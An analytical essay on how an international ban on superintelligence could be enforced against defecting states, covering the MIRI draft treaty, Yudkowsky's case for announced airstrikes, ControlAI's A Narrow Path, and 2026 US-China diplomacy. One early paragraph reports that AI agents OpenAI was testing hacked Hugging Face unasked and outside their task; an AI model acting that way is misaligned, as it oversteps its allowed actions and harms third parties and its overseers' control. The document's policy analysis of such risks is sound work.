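# Enforcing an international ban on superintelligence against defecting states

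## What a ban would forbid and how a state could break it

An international ban on superintelligence would be a treaty in which states agree not to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. Several groups have published drafts or outlines of such a treaty, but no state has signed one. The proposals differ most on what members would do about a state that tries to build it anyway.

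### What the ban would cover

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report with a full draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors could do little with the definition because nobody can reliably predict which systems will be dangerous. The MIRI draft therefore adds a working definition, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits on AI development without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A state could thus break the ban by training a commercial chatbot, if the training run exceeded those limits without authorization.

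Autonomy matters as much as intelligence. Autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps without a person directing each one, and current systems already do this to a degree. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and that the attack had nothing to do with their task. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that people decide when to fire nuclear weapons, but superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives. Rules about who may use them would therefore come too late, and Miotti wants governments to prevent them from existing at all.

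Most proposals would do this by controlling computer chips, because companies need many of them to make a large model. A model is a network of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine its behavior. Engineers set the weights through a training run, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's performance. They measure the scale of a run in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps half that in practice, so the run would take one chip roughly 250 years, or a thousand chips working together about three months.

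Miotti points out that data centers with thousands of specialized chips use as much power as small cities, are easy to see in satellite images, and depend on a very narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs from Nvidia in the United States, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Other states can therefore count chips, photograph buildings and refuse to sell equipment. None of these methods works on algorithms, which also matter because better ones reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three every year, so they would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Miotti thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small for anyone to monitor within a few years.

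### Why one defector might be enough

Arms control treaties can usually work despite some failures. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and has been in force since 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and they built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty survived, and most observers still credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down.

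Scher and colleagues would consider a ban on superintelligence with the same record a failure. They write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they rate a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They believe that nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, so even a well-meaning builder would lose it, and that nobody else could contain the damage afterwards. Someone who accepts both claims will want enforcement that reaches every state, including those that never agreed to the ban.

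The premise is in dispute, and the case for strict enforcement weakens without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a lone defector would be a serious danger, but the rest of the world might survive and contain it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it, which seems fair of the essay's opening. But MIRI's pessimism, at least in its strong form, is a minority position too. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely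 bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Scher and colleagues reply that a 10% risk is already unacceptable, and that no other industry is allowed to run such a risk. This is a strong argument for a ban, but it is less useful for deciding how to enforce one, because harsher enforcement carries its own risk of war. If superintelligence means near-certain extinction, almost any risk of war is worth running to stop it. If the chance is one in ten, or one in a hundred, an attack on a nuclear-armed state might be the greater danger. Doubts about how likely extinction is therefore weaken the case for military strikes most, and hardly affect the case for inspections.

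Even if a defecting state could control its superintelligence, it might gain unrivalled economic and military power, which rivals would also want to prevent. The prospect of that power gives leaders a strong motive to defect, unless they expect the technology to kill them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are badly wrong, but the treaty would still have to deal with leaders who believe them.

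### Three ways to defect

A defecting state is one that works towards superintelligence despite the ban. It may be a treaty member that cheats in secret, a former member that has withdrawn, or a state that never signed.

If a state cheats in secret, the hard part is detecting it. The state has agreed to admit inspectors, so the other parties have legal access, but they need to know which building to enter and have evidence that will convince one another. They would rely on national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing), whistleblowers and the inspections themselves. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a handful of people using ordinary hardware to look for a different route to machine intelligence.

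A state that withdraws from the ban announces it, so detection is less of a problem at the start. The danger is that the state keeps the chips, factories and trained engineers it may have acquired legitimately as a member. North Korea left the NPT to pursue nuclear weapons, and the sanctions that followed did not stop it. The useful time to act is therefore before the withdrawal takes effect. The MIRI draft would require a state to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence may refuse, and the remaining parties would then know they had little time.

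A state that never signed the treaty has broken no promise and does not have to accept inspections. Members can refuse to sell it chips and chipmaking machines, monitor it from outside, and offer it security or access to permitted AI if it joins. They would have to justify any use of force against it as self-defense, since it never consented to the treaty's penalties. How much its absence matters depends on which state it is. In their 2025 report, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A ban would accomplish little unless both countries joined, but it might work for some time without most small states.

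States can also move between these positions. For example, a party might cheat secretly until inspectors find the project, then withdraw.

### The escalation ladder

Proposals for enforcement usually start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if the defecting state carries on. In order, the rungs are:

1. **Inspection.** Inspectors check declared data centers, and a party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection there at short notice.
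2. **Diplomatic and economic pressure.** Other states protest, appeal to the UN Security Council, impose sanctions and cut off the supply of AI chips.
3. **Sabotage.** Other states damage the project covertly, for example with a cyberattack on the data center.
4. **Military strikes.** Other states openly destroy the chips or the buildings that house them.

Proposals differ on whether enforcement should include force. Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses and does not mention force. As a last resort, the MIRI draft authorizes sabotage, seizure of chips and military action, which it collectively calls "Protective Actions".

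How far the other states must escalate, and how quickly, depends largely on breakout time, which is the time between a state's decision to break the ban and its success in building what the ban forbids. In that time, the other states have to discover the project, agree on what they have found, choose a response and make it work. If the project takes one year, sanctions that take three years to hurt the state will be too slow to stop it.

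Breakout time depends on what the state owns when it starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this, because people would lose the use of existing AI. They accept a shorter breakout time instead, and hope that strong verification and the will to act on it will compensate. How short it would be is unknown, because nobody knows how far the best current models are from superintelligence, but it has probably been shrinking. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. A defector that already had such models could also use them to build better ones.

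### Where politics stands in late 2026

No statement, letter or summit of the past fourteen months has created an enforceable ban. The most direct call for one came in October 2025, when researchers and public figures asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

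People inside the AI companies have asked for less than a ban. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei adopted the term in September, with the caveat that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November he outlined legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. MIRI is also worried about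 defectors, but concludes that a halt should be enforced against them.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, takes a position in between. It wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would still move towards superintelligence, but slowly and openly. A state that secretly raced ahead would wreck this plan too, so a slowdown needs inspectors almost as much as a ban does.

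Among governments, the clearest interest in verification comes from states that do not lead in AI. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers, none of them American or Chinese, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They did not ask for a ban, but they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The same week, at the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill for a permanent ban, described in Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), but it would be US law, and Congress has not passed it. On November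 9, six states and ten companies became the first signatories of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" as the general term for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set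 up AI safety channel*). The name of the "super intelligence" accord that Trump and six AI companies signed days later is misleading too. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it contains none of the prohibitions that a treaty would.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

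## Bans backed by military force: Yudkowsky, Soares and the MIRI draft

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would track every AI chip sold. If they learned that a country outside the agreement was building a large chip cluster, he wrote, they should fear a violation of the halt more than a war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

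Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional strikes by states, though states should be ready to carry them out even against a nuclear power. He also defended his bluntness, saying that anyone who proposes an effective treaty should admit that it may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families, so that opponents can argue that the harm is too great.

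### The case for predictable force

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that all law ultimately rests on force. Someone who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses to pay the fine, then tries to escape from jail will eventually face armed guards. Hardly anyone gets that far, because people know the rule and can obey it. He wants the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" in the same way. A government would not smuggle thousands of chips into an undeclared building by accident, so a state could easily avoid being attacked.

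Like Scher and colleagues, he thinks the rule must hold everywhere, since one data center in Iceland would be enough to defeat it. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, not save 5% of the people. This is also one of his arguments against violence by individuals, such as the Molotov cocktail attack on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips, whereas a treaty could stop all of them at once.

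A worldwide ban would have to apply to states that never accepted it. Yudkowsky concedes to his critics that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that threatening a state that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He does not think a ban could work if every country had to join voluntarily, but he thinks a coalition of nuclear powers could enforce one even if Russia, for example, refused to join.

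The coalition would have to announce all this well in advance. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, Yudkowsky would have diplomats tell its government that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He believes many wars began because one side failed to predict what would make the other fight. On one view he cites, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite language of British warnings for softness. Saddam Hussein is supposed to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

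The Kuwait example supports Yudkowsky better. About a week before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait, and a plain threat might have changed his mind. But a clear threat deters only if the other side believes it. Britain publicly promised in March 1939 to defend Poland, and Hitler still doubted that it would fight. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to say that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using military force, and no major government has said anything close to that.

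Another common objection is that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce such a ban. Yudkowsky replies that some people made the same prediction about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Governments then slowed the spread of those weapons for decades, and almost nobody had to deal with a nuclear inspector in daily life. He thinks a ban on building superintelligence would add very little to what ordinary people are forbidden to do. This seems right for most people, though AI researchers and chip companies would face much closer supervision than they do now.

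### Who wrote the treaty, and what changed

Yudkowsky wrote the two essays alone and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, MIRI's president. He did not write the treaty, though people often associate it with him. In the book, he and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, so every government has a selfish reason to stop every other government from building it, first by warning and, if the warning fails, by sabotage or a conventional strike.

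MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned the idea into treaty language. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had already proposed an international body to monitor AI and enforce a ban. The book's website then published MIRI's full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. On the accompanying page, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI credits the team, explains that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and admits that the drafters are not policy experts and may have made "some foolish mistakes". In November 2025, four members of the team published a revised and much longer version in the report by Scher and colleagues.

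Between the two versions the team replaced a world organization with a partnership between two powers.

| | Website draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | An Executive Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, under a conference of all parties | An Executive Council of the United States and China, which may later admit others |
| Most Council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
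| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Amendments | Every party must accept them | The Council adopts them by consensus |

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for the change. No agreement would work without the United States and China, and two states can revise the rules faster than 15 can. They also expect powerful countries to join only if the terms suit their security interests. Under the website draft, eight smaller states could have sent inspectors into an American military base against an American vote, and the US Senate would be very unlikely to ratify that. The United States and China could accept the new version more readily, but it would be much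 harder to enforce against them.

The articles on disputes, force and withdrawal are almost the same in both drafts.

### Why the draft spells out force

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no article that lets one member bomb another's reactor. States have nevertheless attacked nuclear sites, and everyone who signs such a treaty knows that they might. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could also leave the threat implicit. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence central to the scheme and think it works better when every government knows what the response will be. They are thinking especially of leaders who expect superintelligence to benefit them, since deterring those leaders depends on their fear of the response rather than of the technology.

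Permitting force explicitly also lets the treaty limit it, by requiring a state to explain an airstrike and to stop when the danger has passed. The drafters assume that frightened governments would attack with or without permission, and they write that no agreement can prevent a party from doing what it considers necessary for its security. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict, because it gives governments inspections, a dispute procedure and economic penalties to try first.

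This argument is persuasive if governments become as frightened as the drafters expect. If they don't, the article might go unused, or a government might use it as an excuse to attack a rival. The precedents in the report don't settle how governments would act. They include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states use force to stop weapons programs, but no attacker relied on a treaty in which the target had agreed that other members might attack it.

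The draft also makes force easier to use. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must move every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that it declares to the other members. Scher and colleagues note that concentrating the chips would help inspectors and also make the chips easier for other parties to disable. They considered requiring data centers to be away from cities but decided against it, partly because they expect that attackers could usually shut one down without much collateral damage.

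### What members get in return

Only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, contribute to superintelligence, and states that stay out lose access to both the chips and the machines that make them. Members can keep their data centers and go on using existing AI models. They could also train small models, below 10²² FLOP, without approval, and larger ones up to 10²⁴ FLOP with it. They could exceed that limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars if the coalition's technical body judged the project safe.

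This is modeled on the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. The terms are less generous in one respect, since many countries already own the chips they would be allowed to keep. They would also have to show their training code and data to outside officials. A company in Germany or India would need both an American and a Chinese inspector to sign off on a medium-sized training run, and either could refuse. The Council's members would, however, pay for the technical body's regular budget.

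Taiwan is important to the chip supply, but it probably could not sign the agreement because China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the approach already used for nuclear controls. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States.

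Offering members continued use of AI has become riskier since the team wrote the draft. In August 2025 they did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence research, so inspectors could concentrate on detecting new training. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control how people use them. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors. A ban adopted now would have to supervise everyday use of the best models more closely or take some of them away from members, and either would make membership less attractive.

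### From suspicion to force

Article X leaves the gathering of evidence for enforcement mainly to the parties' own intelligence services. Each party promises not to interfere with the others' satellites and other national technical means, and not to hide its activities from them. Whistleblowers are the other important source of evidence. Parties may not punish them or enforce confidentiality contracts against them, and must offer asylum to them and their families.

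A party with credible information about a suspicious site can request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The requesting state and the host must both approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, though the Council can change this limit.

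Article XI covers disputes, including complaints that another party has misused force. A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten days. Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it may impose extra monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

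Article XII covers these actions, which do not depend on the Council's recommendation. Any party may act on its own if it has credible evidence that a state or a private group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target may be a member or an outsider. The drafters base this on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. They read that right as permitting preemptive action here, which many international lawyers would dispute.

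Except in an emergency, a party must try other measures before using force, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must make the appeal, but a veto would not prevent it from using force. The party may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware and the facilities that directly support it. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The party may not use it to annex territory, overthrow a government or take resources.

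The attacker must also publish a statement, immediately or as soon as security permits, giving the attack's purpose, its targets, and the conditions under which it will end. The attack must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has gone. Other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews each case afterwards and can apply Article XI penalties to a party that acted unnecessarily or used too much force.

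If the target is a member, it has also promised not to retaliate, but few governments would feel bound by that promise after an airstrike. The promise may do more to restrain the target's allies, because it would give them a legal reason to stay out.

A state cannot avoid these measures by withdrawing. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. The drafters found no withdrawal clause in earlier treaties that demands as much. After leaving, the state remains subject to Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare this to North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned for its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

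### A mid-sized party hides a cluster

Suppose a member with a modest technology industry declares most of its chips but keeps 2,000 H100s in a building on an army base. The hidden chips would cost about $60 million at 2025 prices. Running at half their top speed, they would perform around 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone may keep in one place without monitoring, would need about four years.

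An engineer from the project flees to Japan with photographs. If Japan follows Article XI, it sends a complaint and waits up to five days for an explanation. The host government replies that the building houses a weather computer. Japan asks for a challenge inspection, the United States and China approve it the same day, and the host then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. They would arrive about six days after the complaint at the earliest. It could take longer, because the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide.

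That is fast for arms control, but it gives the host nearly a week's warning. Two thousand H100s fit into 250 ordinary servers, which a few trucks could carry away, and inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site only once the Council calls the inspection. Japan would do better to skip the complaint and go straight to the Council, as Article X allows. It is less clear whether inspectors would find such a site without the engineer.

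Once they are inside, the legal position depends on how the chips have been used. Hiding the cluster is a violation in any case. If the records show an unauthorized run above the limit, the treaty presumes that the state was trying to build superintelligence, and Japan does not have to prove intent. If the chips have been idle or have only run existing models, the presumption does not apply, but the Council could still order the government to surrender them. A mid-sized country facing the United States and China together would have good reason to comply, and the dispute would probably end there.

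If the government refused to admit the inspectors, it would commit a second violation and make the accusation more believable. Members would stop trading with it, freeze its assets and take the matter to the Security Council. If the work continued, any member could disable the cluster, perhaps with a missile or a cyberattack that cut its power. The government might then announce its withdrawal, but it would remain a party for 12 months and would still be a legitimate target after that.

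How quickly other states would need to act is a matter of judgment. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the scale of DeepSeek-R1, and the drafters chose it to leave a wide margin. The hidden cluster could exceed this limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger. Other states would then have time to try sanctions, unless the project had found much more efficient algorithms. To justify skipping the earlier steps in an emergency, they would need evidence of such a discovery or of a far larger cluster.

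### When the United States or China cheats

Now suppose that the 2,000 chips, or 200,000, are in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. China suspects the United States, or the reverse, and asks the Council for a challenge inspection. The Council has two members and decides by consensus, so the accused state can block the inspection. As the draft is written, that state could also block a finding that it broke the agreement, an order to give up chips, a call for sanctions and a recommendation of Protective Actions. It could do the same for an ally. If it attacked another country's data center, it could also prevent the Council from condemning the attack.

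The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The MIRI team borrowed the inspections but not the voting rule, which would not work on a Council of two because the accuser would decide alone if the accused could not vote. Admitting more states would solve this only if the Council also gave up consensus, and the two founders would have to agree to that.

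Under the draft, neither power has to rely on the Council. Each verifies compliance using its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who knows about a secret project can take the evidence directly to the United States. Most importantly, Article XII gives each party its own right to act. The American government could block a finding against itself, but a Chinese cyberattack on its hidden data center would still not violate the treaty if the evidence was credible and the response proportionate.

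The veto also matters less at declared sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips there, and each power's inspectors must approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in the other's territory. Both powers could therefore retaliate without violence. If Washington refused an inspection in Nevada, Beijing could withhold approval from every new American run above that threshold until Washington allowed the inspection. The refusal would also suggest that Washington was hiding something, since a government with nothing to hide would usually lose less by admitting inspectors than by letting its rival suspect a serious violation. Refusing access to a secret military base would be weaker evidence, because a state may want to protect the base for reasons unrelated to AI.

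The agreement between the United States and China therefore resembles the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, in which each side checked the other and judged the evidence for itself. The usual remedy for cheating was to complain and, if that failed, to leave. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 because it believed Russia was violating it, and both countries survived. If either power left a ban on superintelligence for the same reason, the race the ban was meant to prevent would resume. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

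The right to act alone is also a much weaker deterrent between these two countries than against a mid-sized one. Without a joint finding, other governments would have to decide whether to believe the accuser or the accused, and many would side with the one they depended on. Economic pressure would come from a divided coalition. The threat of a military strike would be hard to believe because the target would have nuclear weapons.

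The report mentions some stronger arrangements that the drafters left out to keep deterrence to a minimum. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They could require new chips to have hardware locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing the license. Or they could move their most important data centers to third countries, which could confiscate them if one of the owners left the treaty. These measures would make an open breakout harder even for a superpower, because the other side could stop it without firing a missile. They would do little against the hidden cluster in Nevada if its chips were older than the treaty, because nobody could have installed a switch or a lock in them.

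## Bans backed by institutions and economic isolation: A Narrow Path and the coalition proposal

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, also wants a treaty against superintelligence, but its plans rely mainly on laws, inspectors and trade. *A Narrow Path*, which it published in October 2024, describes the institutions that would run such a ban. A later proposal explains how a group of smaller states could press the rest to join, even if the United States and China refused at first.

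### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, largely through national laws. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undermine those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure and predict intelligence, and then build powerful AI that stays under human control.

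The 20-year figure is partly meant to test the plan. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls it a "forcing function" because a fixed target makes planners ask whether their measures would hold for that long. Miotti also thinks governments need about 20 years to build new institutions and a new science. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti expects it to automate most labor even without superintelligence.

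Phase 0 would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the computers they run on, and AIs whose abilities the developer cannot bound in advance. The developer of a program that finds cancer in scans can be confident that it will not hack anything, but the developer of a general chatbot usually can't, and would have to find a way to show that the chatbot won't. A licensing system would limit how generally capable the remaining systems could become, mostly through limits on computation. Since better algorithms could produce a dangerous model below those limits, the plan would also count an AI as over the limit if it outperformed people who do remote work, however little computation it had used.

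An early objection to the rule against AIs improving AIs was that it would be too unpopular to pass. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a person. That exempts most ordinary software but hardly any modern AI, since training is a form of optimization. The rule would be more burdensome today than in 2024, because AI companies now use their models to build the next ones.

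Each country would have a regulator that could stop a training run, revoke licenses, have teams fired, prosecute individuals, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut them down. One reader asked why a provider that loses money from a shutdown should control the switch, and suggested giving the regulator control and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns.

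ControlAI has since campaigned for these national measures one country at a time. The group's *Direct Institutional Plan* proposes a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on precursors such as automated AI research, and a licensing system. ControlAI has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States. A regulator with such powers could stop almost any company but could do little about a project that its own government was running or protecting.

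### What would happen to a state that cheats

Phase 1 is supposed to deal with governments. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would track the world's AI chips and check that each country enforces the common rules. States would also monitor one another.

The plan limits the computing power of each data center as well as the size of each training run. Miotti compares the purpose to nuclear breakout time, since inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate how long an illegal run there would take. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, a site running them at half their top speed would need more than six years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. A government that smuggled in another 9,000 chips would need under eight months. A government with only the original 1,000 could also finish in under eight months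 if it waited about two years before starting and the computation required kept falling by a factor of three a year. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, or the warning it provides would soon disappear.

A government could also split the run among many legal data centers. Miotti argues that this would be inefficient because chips in different places exchange data slowly. That helps, but a state willing to waste computing power might do it anyway, so inspectors would also have to monitor what the chips are doing.

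The interviewer raised the common complaint that international law lacks strong enforcement. Miotti replied that countries should sanction those that break the rules and make membership attractive enough that most want to join. Miotti also cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the worldwide rejection of human cloning as evidence that states can restrain themselves.

The last two examples are weak evidence that a ban can stop determined cheats. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, and the treaty had no inspectors who could discover it. A ban on superintelligence would also have to resist much stronger temptation than a ban on human cloning, because cloning a person offers a government very little, while superintelligence might offer it economic and military dominance.

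Miotti did not rule out force. In Miotti's view, the alternative to cooperation is for one country to force the others to stop, which among nuclear powers means nuclear war, so governments should try "the cooperation route" first. Miotti thus treats war as the outcome to avoid, whereas Yudkowsky and the MIRI draft use the announced threat of an attack to deter states from cheating.

The main attraction for members would be GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory for research on safe and powerful AI. A state that takes part can see what its rivals' best scientists are doing and expect a share of the results, so it has less reason to fear falling behind. If it leaves, it loses both, but its scientists would still remember what they had learned. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a uranium enrichment project that Britain, West Germany and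 the Netherlands ran together, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. A joint AI laboratory would need very good security, or it could shorten the breakout time of every member.

### Would the plan work in China?

In 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an AI safety organization, hosted an exercise in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant asked how the plan would fare in China and expected trouble from regulators, local governments, companies and the national leadership.

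The plan calls for regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", which they won't have in a one-party state. Chinese regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns, when the Party asks them to, and may look away when a powerful company or ministry objects. The critic cites the payments company Ant Group, whose share sale regulators blocked at the last minute in 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them. This is an odd example of weak enforcement, because it also shows how quickly the Chinese state can stop a very large company when its leaders want to. Regulators' independence is also limited in the United States, where President Trump ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to submit their major regulations to the White House for review.

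Local officials have their own reasons to cheat, because their careers depend on growth. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province with a successful AI company might similarly help it by delaying inspections and editing safety reports.

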